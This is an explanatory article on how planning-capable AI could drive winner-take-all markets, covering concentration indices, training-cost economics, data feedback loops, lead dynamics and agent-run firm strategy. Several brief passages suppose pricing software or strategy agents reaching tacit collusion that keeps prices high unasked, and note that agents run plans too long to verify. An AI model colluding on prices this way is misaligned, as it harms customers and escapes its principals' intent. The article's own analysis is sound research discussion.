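# Planning-capable AI and winner-take-all markets: economic mechanisms, evidence and governance

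## What planning ability in AI is and what winner-take-all means

In a winner-take-all market, a small advantage brings one firm nearly all the sales or profit. When a few firms share them, economists call the market "winner-take-most". Economists had long studied the related idea of natural monopoly in industries such as gas and electricity when writers in the 1990s and early 2000s applied the winner-take-all idea to internet companies. Interest has revived because artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now pursue long plans, bargain, set prices and advise managers on strategy. If those abilities mostly help firms that are already ahead, a few firms could capture most of the gains. How likely this is depends a good deal on the ability and the market.

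### Planning and strategy

Planning capability is the ability to choose and carry out a sequence of actions towards a distant goal, and to revise those actions as results come in. Strategic capability is the ability to plan while taking into account how rivals, partners and customers will respond.

A haulage company planning tomorrow's deliveries has a large problem to solve, because a single van with fifteen stops can make them in more than a trillion different orders. Theenterprise must also revise the schedule during the day as roads close and vans break down, but these disruptions are not caused by an opponent trying to defeat the schedule.

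Now the company considers opening in a neighbouring town, where one rival has all the business and earns 10 million dollars a year from it. If the company enters and the rival leaves its prices alone, each would earn 4 million. If the rival slashes its prices, the company would lose 2 million and the rival would still make 1 million. Once the company has entered, the rival does better by keeping its prices, so the threat of a price war looks empty and the company should enter. But suppose the rival also serves nine other towns, and other hauliers are watching. Giving way here could invite entry into the other nine, so a price war may be the rival's best move. The company should then stay out, even though the town's roads, fuel costs and customers are the same.

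The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* makes the same distinction with a simpler example. Someone who wants to kick a rock down a hill needs to know its weight and the slope, but someone who wants to kick a person down the hill also has to consider what that person expects and how they will retaliate. The entry also explains why economists managed without strategic reasoning for so long. Under perfect competition, each firm can take the behavior of all the others as given, and so can a monopolist with many small customers. Strategic capability matters most between these extremes, in markets where a few firms watch one another and one of them might pull ahead of the rest.

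An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as email or payments, to act over many steps rather than only answer questions. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system trained on huge quantities of text. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), an August survey of ways to check what agents do, counts 5 to 30 actions as a short plan, typical of customer service, and 50 to 500 or more as a long one. Software engineering and navigating the open web fall in the long group, and agents in late 2026 do both. According to the survey, existing methods cannot verify plans that long, so agents already take on longer plans than anyone can properly check.

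Their strategic ability is harder to establish. *Strat-Reasoner* (2026) argues that models which excel at code and mathematics still do poorly at reasoning about other agents, because they have learnt to reason alone. The paper also proposes a training method to fix this, which is a reason to discount its diagnosis a little. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports contrary evidence from seven tournaments of repeated games, in which models gave a short rationale for each of nearly 32,000 moves. The models regularly wrote about how long the game would last and what their opponent was trying to do.

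Whether that counts as strategy depends on the definition. Two language models classified the rationales, and they agreed well on which ones involved looking ahead but much less on which ones involved modelling the opponent. One counted only explicit guesses at the opponent's type, while the other also accepted reasoning such as "they cooperated, so I will too". *SOM* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an agent must infer the opponent's strategy from the history of play, predict its actions and adjust to them. Many of the looser rationales would probably fail it. Leading models also change quickly. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 OECD brief, reports that a model stays at the frontier of price and quality for only a few months, so a finding from May is weak evidence about the leading models in December. The safer conclusion is that skill at long solo tasks does not by itself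 prove skill against opponents.

### Supplying AI and using it

People arguing about AI and market concentration often treat two questions as one. The first is whether a few companies will dominate the supply of AI. The second is whether firms that use AI will come to dominate other industries, such as haulage, insurance or retail.

The supply of AI and the industries that use it can differ in how concentrated they are. One AI supplier could serve thousands of rival firms without favoring any of them, just as a town's only electricity company can serve thirty competing bakeries. Alternatively, five suppliers might sell nearly identical AI at low prices to every insurer in a country, and the insurer with the most claims records and the best engineers could still outcompete the others because it can do more with the same tool. Those records and engineers are examples of what economists call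 complementary assets, which are the data, customers, capital, skills and routines that a firm needs to profit from a technology.

The OECD brief divides the supply side of AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, data, foundation models (large models that a company trains once at high cost and then uses for many tasks) and applications. High fixed costs and economies of scale contribute most to concentration in chips, cloud computing and foundation models. For applications, the brief lists network effects, switching costs and default placement on devices as sources of concentration. Applications here are AI products, such as chatbots and coding assistants. Companies that buy these products, such as hauliers, fall under the separate question about other industries.

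Foreclosure, in which a firm that controls an input or a sales channel shuts rivals out of it, can link the two markets. If a developer let only one bank use its best model, dominance in AI would create an advantage in banking. The OECD brief warns that selective access to the most capable models could favour large incumbents in finance, cybersecurity and operating systems. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, work against this by giving firms without access to the best closed model a fallback.

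### What pushes a market towards one firm

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) define "winner-takes-all" dynamics as a combination of features, including scale economies, network effects and switching costs, that over the medium to long run favour "the emergence of a dominant undertaking or in some cases even a monopolist". An undertaking, in EU law, is roughly a firm. The guidelines appeared on 3 September and do not bind the courts.

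Economies of scale exist when cost per unit falls as a firm produces more. Suppose a model costs 1 billion dollars to train and 10 dollars a year to run for each customer. The average cost per customer falls from 110 dollars with 10 million customers to 20 dollars with 100 million. If two firms each train such a model and split the 100 million customers equally, each has an average cost of 30 dollars, and together they spend 3 billion dollars to serve customers one firm could serve for 2 billion.

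That is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than any combination of two or more. Competition in such a market is also hard to sustain. If the two models are interchangeable, each firm gains by undercutting the other as long as the price is above 10 dollars, and at 10 dollars neither recovers its billion. In *When Are Internet Platforms “Winner Take All”?* (2026), the American antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp writes that the traditional response was to accept the single firm and let government set its prices, as with gas and electricity. He adds that such regulation led to overinvestment and weakened the incentive to innovate.

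Network effects work through customers instead of costs. A messaging service is worth more to each user as more people join it, which is a direct network effect. Payment cards have an indirect one, because shoppers want a card that shops accept and shops want to accept the card that shoppers carry. A newcomer therefore has to win over both groups at once. The barrier is lower when people use several services side by side ("multi-homing"), because they can add the newcomer without dropping a service they already use. AI may have a similar effect, in which more users bring more data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. The European Commission counts these data-driven network effects among the possible barriers to entry, and for AI development it singles out access to large, high-quality datasets and the computing power to analyse them.

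Switching costs are what a customer loses in money, time or data by changing supplier. An accountancy practice whose AI agent has spent two years working through its clients' files will switch to a rival only if the improvement outweighs what the practice would lose by starting again. Inertia also keeps customers from leaving for a slightly better supplier.

All three bear on contestability, which is how easily a new or smaller firm can displace the leader. A leader in a contestable market cannot raise prices for long without attracting a cheaper competitor. The OECD brief treats contestability over time as the critical issue for AI, more important than current market concentration. It notes that leadership in foundation models has changed hands repeatedly, but expects the structural risks to grow because a few firms control the chips, data and skilled people, and many of the leading firms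 operate at several layers at once.

### Concentration and market power

Concentration is the share of sales, profit or assets that the largest firms hold. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. Squaring gives large firms extra weight.

| Market shares (%) | Working | Index | Number of equal-sized firms that would give the same index |
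|---|---|---|---|
| Ten firms with 10 each | 10 × 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| 90, 10 | 8,100 + 100 | 8,200 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

The last column is 10,000 divided by the index. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) defines markets between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and those above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A market with four competitors at 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent is well above the 1,800 threshold, though few people would call it winner-take-all. In highly concentrated markets, US agencies presume that a merger is likely to enhance market power if it adds more than 100 points to the index. A merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² exceeds *a*² + *b*² by that amount. Merging the two smallest firms in the example would therefore add 400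 points. Brown's *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission was still relying on the guidelines behind these numbers for AI deals in January 2026.

The index's usefulness depends on how the market is defined. Hovenkamp points out that Amazon has 40% of American online retail but only 4% of all retail. Amazon alone contributes 1,600 points to the index if the market is online retail, but 16 if it is all retail. The index also doesn't show how long a firm stays dominant. A market scores 8,200 whether the same firm holds 90% for twenty years or a different firm holds 90% each year.

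Market power, as distinct from concentration, is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level. The European Commission also includes the ability to keep quality, variety or innovation below that level, which makes the definition useful for free products. A firm with 90% of sales may have little market power if a price rise would bring in competitors within weeks. Eight petrol stations of equal size, with a concentration index of only 1,250, may have a lot of it if each has learnt that the other seven will match a price cut. Such behaviour is called tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high by reacting to one another without an explicit agreement. Software that monitors rivals' prices and responds at once could make tacit collusion easier.

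European law adds the concept of dominance, which a firm either has or lacks, whereas market power comes in degrees. Barring exceptional circumstances, the European Commission treats a share of 50% or more over a sustained period as enough to show dominance. It considers dominance generally unlikely below 40%. Two of its qualifications matter for AI. High shares are weaker evidence of dominance in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles, where they may not last, and a firm can be dominant while losing money. The 50% threshold also makes the September definition broader than the ordinary meaning of winner-take-all, since a firm with half the market has not taken all of it.

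### Are such markets becoming more common?

The European Commission says the digitalisation of the economy makes winner-takes-all dynamics "increasingly common". Hovenkamp replied in October that this statement appears to have no support, and that most digital platforms operate in competitive markets. The internet has more than 25 million active e-commerce sites, and over a million new firms start selling online each year. Digital newspapers benefit from size much as other platforms do, yet the *New York Times*, with 12.8 million digital subscribers, shares the market with the *Wall Street Journal*, with about 4.5 million, and many smaller papers. Hovenkamp finds few monopolies even among the technology giants, chiefly Google's in search and advertising technology. Microsoft has 65% of the market for desktop operating systems but 5% of the market for search.

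Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A count of websites doesn't measure how sales are divided among them, so a handful of firms could take most of the money even with 25 million sites. A few dominated markets can also matter a great deal if they are as large as search. Still, Hovenkamp is right that the guidelines contain no data for the trend implied by "increasingly common."

Hovenkamp argues that predictions of winner-take-all failed mainly because of product differentiation. Customers flock to the biggest network when all are identical, but if networks differ, people choose the one that suits them and several survive. Search engines all tried to do the same thing, and one firm won. By this argument, the outcome in AI depends on whether customers see the leading models as interchangeable, like search engines, or as distinct, like newspapers. Models that differ in price, in languages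 or in skill at particular jobs leave room for several suppliers. However, differentiation among AI suppliers does not determine whether winner-take-all occurs among the companies that buy from them, such as haulage companies and insurers.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Economic models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how high training costs must be before only one supplier survives, or what happens when every firm in an industry lets an AI set its strategy. They cannot show whether those assumptions hold. Tests in which agents run businesses or bargain for people show whether the capability exists, at least in a setting that researchers built. Experiments that give AI advice to some business owners but not others can show whether stronger or weaker performers gain more, which bears directly on whether leaders increase their lead. Pricing experiments between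 agents are a narrower test of whether tacit collusion appears when nobody has asked for it.

Market data show how prices, shares and entry have changed so far, but a few years of figures from a young industry are a poor guide to its eventual structure. The only evidence about the long run is historical. Steam, electricity and computing were general-purpose technologies, which spread through most industries and prompted further inventions in them. Their history can show whether concentration rose afterwards and how long the rise took. Past antitrust cases and regulations show whether governments have managed to open up a market once one firm had won it.

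## Economic models of the companies that supply AI

By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had built models better than the original GPT-4, and by many accounts the leading laboratories barely charged enough to cover the cost of running their models. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) argued that a market this competitive could still end up with one dominant supplier. The argument begins with the cost of making a foundation model.

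### Training costs and scarce inputs

A developer pays for a model at three points. Pre-training produces the general model and costs by far the most. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a particular job, such as reading medical records, and is much cheaper. Running the model costs a little each time someone uses it.

As an illustration, suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and $2 to supply each unit of service, such as one customer's use for a month. A developer that sells one billion units has an average cost of $4 per unit, including $2 for training, while one that sells 100 million units has an average cost of $22. At a price of $5, the larger developer makes a profit and the smaller one loses $17 per unit.

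Economies of scope widen the difference. The same pre-trained model can edit prose, plan holidays and check computer code, so a developer that sells to ten industries can spread the $2 billion over all of them. A company that sells only to hospitals must recover the whole sum from hospitals or rent a general model from somebody else.

Korinek and Vipra also point out that spending on computing power ("compute") for frontier models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. As this fixed cost rises, a market of a given size has room for fewer firms. Suppose customers buy one billion units a year at $10, which leaves $8 a unit after running costs, and each developer must train a new $2 billion model every year. The $8 billion pays for four developers. If training costs triple each year while the market only doubles, there is room for two developers a year later and one the year after that.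 If the market quadruples each year instead, there is room for five and then seven. Korinek and Vipra don't claim to know whether training costs or the market will grow faster. The example also assumes that the price stays at $10, but competition would probably lower it if the models are close substitutes.

Developers compete for data and talent as well as scarce chips. High-quality public text is running out, and 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's web crawler, so companies with their own platforms and archives have an advantage. Developers can generate artificial training data, but that takes more compute. Researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of compute and other good researchers, so a newcomer has to pay more to hire them.

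### How the market could tip

Korinek and Vipra compare the AI market with the internet platforms of the early 2000s. A first mover appeared, many rivals followed, and they lost money for years until most of them gave up. The survivors then raised their prices. Investors had funded so many entrants because each hoped to back a survivor, so one would expect low prices and many competitors early in a market that later tips. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, describes a quicker version of this process, in which a crash like those of the railroad era lets dominant firms absorb their failing rivals.

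AI resembles platforms least in network effects. Someone who uses ChatGPT gains almost nothing when a neighbour signs up. Economies of scale and customers' inertia matter in both markets. Data might too, and the theory about data is more developed.

### When customers' data improve the product

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models the data feedback loop with an incumbent and an entrant that compete on price. A product's value to customers is a base amount plus an amount that rises with the number of past customers, until more data stop helping. Both firms look ahead, so either may sell at a loss now to learn from the customers it gains.

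Suppose an incumbent's assistant has learnt all it can and is worth $12 a year to each customer. An entrant's assistant is worth $10, but its algorithm is better, and a year of data would raise its value to $13. Both cost the same to run. The incumbent can cut its price to cost, so the entrant has to sell at $2 below cost for a year to win customers. After that, it earns $1 a year from each of them. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, those later profits are worth $9, which exceeds the $2 loss, so entry is profitable. If the same learning took ten years, the entrant would lose about $13 per customer in today's money to gain about $3.50, and the incumbent would be safe. So a large stock of data protects an incumbent only if a rival would be slow to catch up or has little left to learn.

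In this version every customer's data improve the product for everyone. A smart thermostat, by contrast, learns one household's habits and is no better for the house next door. The household becomes reluctant to switch, but the manufacturer gains no advantage with new buyers. Hagiu and Wright find that the two kinds of learning produce a true network effect when combined. Customers know they will be reluctant to leave later, so they try to choose the product that others will choose and improve. Google probably benefits from this effect in search, even though anyone can switch to Bing for free.

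These effects are probably weaker in practice. Hagiu and Wright note in *Is knowledge power?* that thermostats learn most of what they need quickly, which helps explain why Google's Nest faces strong competition. Rivals can also copy visible improvements or buy similar data. Data keep their value longest where rare cases matter, as in driver assistance, where going from 99% to 99.99% accuracy takes a great deal of driving and may save lives. Agents that carry out long plans look more like driver assistance than thermostats, because a single unusual case, such as an odd invoice, can spoil the work of many correct steps.

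Korinek and Vipra think user data are not the main source of improvement in the underlying models. The feedback loop between use and improvement may matter more for businesses that adapt a model to their own work. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses two periods in which a business learns to adapt the incumbent's AI model at lower cost as its customers use it, which gives the business a reason to stay. If the business can apply that experience to another AI model, the incumbent is less able to retain it. An accountancy practice with two years of client files in its AI agent can therefore switch more easily if the files, instructions and corrections work equally well with a rival's agent.

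### When AI speeds up AI research

The last feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe had no close equivalent among internet platforms. AI can write programs and help with research, including research on AI, so a laboratory with a better in-house model will build its next model sooner, and that model will help it build the one after. If this continued, the leader could get so far ahead that no other company had a comparable product to sell.

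*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) divides such an explosion into two steps. As AI systems become better and faster at research, they add to the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce then produces better systems. Better chips have long helped engineers design better chips, but people did most of the work. As AI takes over a larger share of research tasks, each advance speeds up more of the work that leads to the next.

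Whether a leading laboratory pulls away from its rivals depends on how fast research gets harder and on what those rivals learn. If every improvement takes twice as much work as the one before, a laboratory whose AI makes it 50% faster will still slow down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a leading laboratory that starts exactly at the point where improvement sustains itself, while two others remain below it. It also considers networks in which advances pass between organisations, so the feedback is not confined to one of them. These results follow from chosen assumptions, and the paper states that they are not forecasts.

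### A simple rule for a lead

Revenue, data and faster research all help a leader extend its lead, while knowledge that leaks to rivals shortens it. The simplest way to combine them is:

next year's gap = (1 + *r* − *s*) × this year's gap

The gap is how far the leader is ahead of its nearest rival, measured in months of progress. The leader's reinvestment advantage, *r*, is the extra lead that each month of lead produces over a year. The leakage rate, *s*, is the share of the gap that rivals close in a year by learning from the leader. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead.

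| | Yearly multiplier | Gap after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.3, *s* = 0.1 | 1.2 | 7.2 months | 14.9 months | 37.2 months |
| *r* = 0.3, *s* = 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.8 months | 2.0 months | 0.6 months |

The leader reinvests equally well in both rows, but its lead grows to more than three years with little leakage and shrinks to about three weeks with a lot. The lead grows whenever *r* is larger than *s*, but slowly when the two are close.

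The rule assumes that *r* and *s* are constant and that a rival never overtakes the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) has a richer model, built for rival countries, in which the follower also does its own research. Leakage closes about 10.6% of the gap each month, which on its own would close roughly 72% in a year. But there is less to learn from a leader who is only slightly ahead, so leakage fades as the follower gets closer, and the follower has to close the rest of the gap through its own research. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely, or 4.4 months if the follower has as much compute as the leader. Gan fitted these numbers to a scenario rather than measuring them.

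### How rivals catch up

Open-weight models raise *s* directly, because a rival can start from one instead of training its own. They probably lower *r* as well. A leader can't charge much more than it costs to run a free model that is nearly as good, so the leader has less money to reinvest. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that cheaper open-weight models have often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year.

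Rivals can also imitate a leader's methods, though this has become harder since the leading laboratories stopped publishing most of them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that secret techniques and shared advances contributed equally to the efficiency gains that let small models match much larger ones, but that secret techniques mattered less at the frontier. This suggests that a follower with enough compute could get near the frontier without all the leader's secrets, but might struggle to match its prices on small models.

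Falling training costs may be the strongest of the three. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They estimated how much capability extra compute buys when the training method stays the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods. On their central estimate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

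At that rate, matching a year-old model that cost $2 billion takes about $330 million, even if chips get no cheaper. In the earlier example, a small developer selling 100 million units had an average cost of $22, against $4 for the large one. Its average cost falls to about $5.30 if it offers a year-old level of capability instead, and to about $2.60 if it offers a two-year-old level, which is less than the leader's $4. The leader has already spent its $2 billion, so it can still respond by cutting its price towards the $2 running cost, but then it may not recover that money.

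The estimate is rough because it relies on three families of Meta's Llama models to measure the effect of extra compute, and the results differ. One family implies a fourfold yearly gain and another a twentyfold gain, and the full range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain. Matching last year's $2 billion model could therefore cost anything from $40 million to the full $2 billion. The estimate also covers only compute for the final training run, not salaries, data or failed experiments.

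Better methods also help the leader, whose next $2 billion buys a better model than its last $2 billion did. Whether customers will pay more for the better model depends on what they need it to do. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer whose spending grows exponentially with one on a fixed budget, when both benefit from the same progress in chips and methods. They prove that the performance gap between the two developers eventually vanishes on any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap lasts unless performance grows extremely slowly with compute.

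This could be decisive for planning ability. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers, one who checks an AI agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be right, and another who wants to hand over the longest job possible. In the illustration below, a frontier model's failure rate per step is always a tenth of a cheap model's, and a single failure ruins the plan.

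| Model | Failures per step | Success on a 100-step plan | Plan length with a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, today | 1 in 100 | 37% | 69 steps |
| Frontier, today | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 693 steps |
| Cheap, later | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | about 6,900 steps |
| Frontier, later | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | about 69,000 steps |

The first engineer soon has little reason to pay for the frontier model, while the second can still give it jobs ten times as long. The exact figures mean little because real agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, but the difference between the two customers doesn't depend on them. Cheap models may become good enough to plan a haulage company's daily schedule, which is a job of limited length. A company that wants an agent to run a year-long product launch may keep paying for the leading model.

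### Why theory cannot supply the numbers

None of these models provides values for *r* and *s*, and small errors in those values matter. If *r* is 0.3, a lead grows to 2.6 times its size in ten years when *s* is 0.2, but shrinks to about a third when *s* is 0.4. Nobody can currently estimate *s* that precisely. Estimating *r* would require knowing how much a laboratory's own AI models speed up its research compared with its rivals' models, and laboratories keep most of that information private.

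The record of how long past leads lasted can help, but it shows only the difference between *r* and *s*. If leads have generally shrunk by a fifth each year, an *r* of 0.1 and an *s* of 0.3 fit the record as well as an *r* of 0.6 and an *s* of 0.8. In the second case, the leaders have a powerful advantage, but leakage more than offsets it. If they stopped releasing open-weight models and kept their best systems for internal use, *s* might halve, and leads would then grow by a fifth each year. In the first case, halving *s* would still leave leads shrinking slightly.

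### Owning what rivals need

A developer could also come to dominate through vertical integration, without a growing technical lead. Korinek and Vipra describe how a developer can join upstream with a company that controls chips, cloud computing or data, or downstream with one that sells products to the final customer. Google does both, since it designs its own AI chips and builds its models into Gmail. Integration can lower prices, because a single firm adds one profit margin where two firms would add two. It also creates opportunities for foreclosure, in which the integrated firm restricts its rivals' access to inputs or customers.

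Suppose a developer earns $1 whenever a rival's coding assistant uses a unit of its model, and $4 on each unit that its own assistant sells. If it slows the rival's access, it loses $1 for every unit of business that leaves the rival, but it profits overall if more than a quarter of that business moves to its own assistant. If the rival can easily switch to another company's model, few customers leave the rival, and the developer only loses a buyer. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) works out when such treatment is profitable, but assumes a single dominant model supplier. Three major companies were selling model access to businesses when the paper appeared in April, so its results fit a market that one supplier already dominates better than they fit the market at that time.

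Market concentration may be a greater danger further up the supply chain. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts the concentration index at about 1,150 for model use but 8,100 for advanced chip packaging.

### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sorts the possible outcomes by how much capital it takes to build a competitive model and by how far models become interchangeable commodities.

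| Scenario | Capital needed | Are models interchangeable? | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Low | Yes | Makers and distributors of applications |
| Brent Crude AI | High | Yes | Owners of infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Low | General models largely are, specialised ones are not | Firms with valuable data in their own field |
| Big AI | High | No | The leading AI developers |

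The table shows which assumptions lead to which market. If training costs keep falling sixfold a year, knowledge leaks quickly, and most customers want tasks that cheap models can complete, the result is Generic AI. If *r* exceeds *s* and customers keep paying for longer plans, the result is Big AI. Gahntz argues that only Big AI would justify the current valuations of the leading developers, though chip and compute providers do well in all four markets. Specialized Frontiers is closest to the outcome Hovenkamp expects from product differentiation.

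Brent Crude AI, in which developers sell interchangeable products, looks the least stable of these economic models. Oil companies also sell an interchangeable product and still recover the cost of their rigs, partly because no single company can pump enough to supply everyone. AI developers would need a similar limit on supply, such as a shortage of chips, to recover their own costs. Without one, a price war would drive some of them out, and those that remained could then raise prices.

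## Economic models of firms that let AI make their strategy

Suppose every haulage company in a region can rent the same excellent planning AI for a small monthly fee, and the companies compete on price. The AI gives none of them an advantage over the others, because they can all use it. If it saves each of ten similar companies $3 per delivery, a company that keeps the whole $3 will lose business to one that cuts its price by $1, which will lose business to one that cuts its price by $2. These price cuts soon pass nearly all the saving to customers.

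Any lasting gain has to go to whoever owns something that rivals lack. Suppose one of the ten hauliers owns the only depot beside the port, which can handle part of the region's traffic, and the AI can use it to save $5 per delivery. Competition lowers the price by $3, because the other nine can match that cut, and the depot's owner keeps the remaining $2. A haulier that rented the depot might lose that $2, since the landlord could raise the rent. This is the complementary-assets argument, and much of the research on AI and business strategy starts from it.

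This does not settle whether concentration will rise, because the haulier by the port was ahead before AI arrived and AI may not widen that lead. Firms with identical tools don't necessarily earn low profits either. Neshenko and Ryall (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, point out that firms have strong incentives not to imitate one another. Ten hauliers with the same agent might settle in ten different niches, such as frozen food or furniture, and all earn well.

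### When a small edge is enough

How much a remaining edge is worth depends on how the market rewards it. Economists often describe this with a contest formula:

p = a^r / (a^r + b^r)

Here *p* is the chance that a firm with ability *a* beats a rival with ability *b*. Ability covers everything that makes the firm's offer better, including its AI, staff and depots. The exponent *r* measures how much a better offer raises the firm's chance of winning. When *r* is low, luck, location and taste decide most sales, as they do for hairdressers, but when *r* is high, the better offer nearly always wins, as in an auction for an identical product.

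| *r* | Chance that a firm 10% better beats one rival | Chance that it beats nine equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 11% |
| 10 | 72% | 22% |
| 30 | 95% | 66% |

A 10% better planner gives a firm little advantage at *r* = 1, but at *r* = 30 the firm wins two-thirds of contracts against nine competitors, so even a market of ten nearly equal firms approaches winner-take-all. The product differentiation that Hovenkamp relies on corresponds to a low *r*.

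AI can change both parts of the formula. If it multiplies every firm's ability by the same number, the odds stay the same. If it adds the same amount to every firm's ability, the stronger firm's relative lead shrinks. But customers may also use AI to compare offers, which raises *r*. Suppose one insurer is 50% better than another and *r* is 5, so it wins 88% of the time. If AI narrows its lead to 25% but customers' shopping agents raise *r* to 10, it wins 90% of the time.

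The formula takes abilities as given. It can't show whether the winner's profits will buy it a bigger edge next year.

### Equal skills and unequal assets

*When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Meng and Chen, March 2026) models that step. In November, Meng and Chen replaced the paper with an employment study, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, so the model is best read as a worked example rather than their current position. It is still useful because it includes both the levelling and concentrating effects of AI.

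Among workers, AI levels. It gives everyone who does a task a common minimum standard, and in the model the spread of wages within an occupation falls by about a fifth. Among firms, profit depends on the stock of complementary assets, *K*:

profit is proportional to K^e, where e = η / (1 − γ)

*η* is the percentage by which output rises when a firm has 1% more assets, and *γ* is the percentage by which it rises with 1% more labour. Meng and Chen set *γ* at 0.55 and estimated that AI raises *η* from 0.142 to 0.323. This raises *e*, the percentage by which profit rises with 1% more assets, from 0.32 to 0.72. A firm with ten times its rival's assets would therefore earn about twice the rival's profit before AI and about five times as much after it.

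That is a big change, but it does not compound. With *e* at 0.72, the large firm has ten times the assets but only five times the profit. If both firms reinvest the same share of their profits, the small firm's assets grow faster in percentage terms, and the ratio between them slowly shrinks. If *e* exceeds 1, the large firm's assets grow faster and the ratio keeps rising. Meng and Chen thought AI might push *e* past 1 within 10 to 20 years, either by making assets matter more or by reducing the role of labour. The claim about labour looks like a mistake, because cutting *γ* from 0.55 to 0.45 makes the denominator larger and lowers *e* from 0.72 to 0.59.

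The estimates are also shaky. One of the six facts the model had to match was the revenue share of the top four firms in AI-intensive industries, which came from a study published in 2020. That was two years before ChatGPT, so the rise in that share was not caused by the kind of AI that managers now ask for strategy.

The more durable part of the model is its explanation of why *η* would rise. A firm produces partly in the old way and partly through AI, and *η* is the output-weighted average of how much each method depends on assets. Suppose the old way has a value of 0.14 and half the output comes through AI. If production through AI depends heavily on the firm's own data and computing power, with a value of 0.50, *η* rises to 0.32. If AI is a cheap commodity that works nearly as well for a firm with few assets, with a value of 0.05, *η* falls to about 0.10, and AI narrows the gaps between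 firms as well as between workers. Better AI can therefore raise or lower concentration, depending on whether using it well requires more assets than the methods it replaces.

### Why cheap AI might still favour pooled capital

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, doubt that open-weight models are enough to produce the levelling result, because the best closed models may stay ahead and, even if they don't, profiting from an open model may still require capital.

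Their argument starts from an old problem in economics. Information costs a lot to produce and almost nothing to copy, so competition drives its price towards zero and its producer can't recover the cost. Patents and copyright are one remedy. Another is that rivals may need years to work out what a discovery is good for, and the discoverer can earn something in the meantime.

AI erodes the second kind of protection. Suppose a small laboratory publishes a cheaper way to coat batteries. A manufacturer might once have needed two years to notice the paper, understand it and adapt the method. If AI does this in a week for every manufacturer, the laboratory loses its head start, and most of the profit goes to the companies that already own battery factories. These companies can also keep their own improvements secret. Small producers of information then have less reason to produce any, while large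 firms have more reason to merge. Vincent and colleagues call the extreme case a "capital singularity", in which one or a few actors hold financial, informational and market power. They propose that information producers bargain collectively over the use of their data.

The first half of this argument is persuasive. The step to a singularity is much weaker, because it relies on the claim that every combination of firms is more powerful than the sum of its parts, with no natural limit. Large firms have always had limits, because they lose information between departments and their managers pursue their own ends. If combining firms always made them more powerful, a single company would have absorbed the economy long before AI. The argument holds only if AI removes the ordinary disadvantages of size, which the paper doesn't model. The paper also underrates the gain for small firms, since the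 two-person workshop can now read every battery paper too.

### Learning only from what was tried

So far, firms have used AI while people decided what the business should do. Neshenko and Ryall model a market in which every firm hands that decision to its own AI agent. Their model suggests much calmer competition than the frenzy some people expect, in which agents find and compete away every profitable position within days, as high-speed trading does in financial markets.

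Each agent has a catalogue of business models, meaning descriptions of what the firm could do and the resources it would need. The catalogue covers everything the agent could put together from its data, so it may hold trillions of entries, many of which no company has ever tried. The agent also has a list of outcomes it can record, such as price or market share, and a library of theories about which business models lead to which outcomes. It gives every theory some initial probability. Each period it goes through the same steps:

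1. It updates the probabilities using the latest result.
2. It forecasts the profit from each business model over a fixed number of periods.
3. It adopts the one with the highest forecast.

The agent sees results only for the business model it adopted. If it forecasts that home delivery would lose money, it never offers it and so never gets evidence that could correct the forecast.

Neshenko and Ryall prove that such a market settles, in finite time, very close to a self-confirming equilibrium. Each firm's choice is then the best one according to its own forecasts, which are accurate about everything that happens but can be badly wrong about things that nobody tries. Unlike in the more familiar Nash equilibrium, a firm might do much better by changing its strategy on its own, but its agent has no reason to find out.

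A small example in the paper shows how this can keep prices high. Two firms each choose how much to produce. The price is 100 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 10 to make. There are three business models: produce 22.5 units, half of a monopolist's output; produce 30, the normal result when two firms compete this way; or produce 45, which drives the price down to cost if both firms do it. The table gives a firm's profit.

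| Own output | Rival makes 22.5 | Rival makes 30 | Rival makes 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 1,013 | 844 | 506 |
| 30 | 1,125 | 900 | 450 |
| 45 | 1,013 | 675 | 0 |

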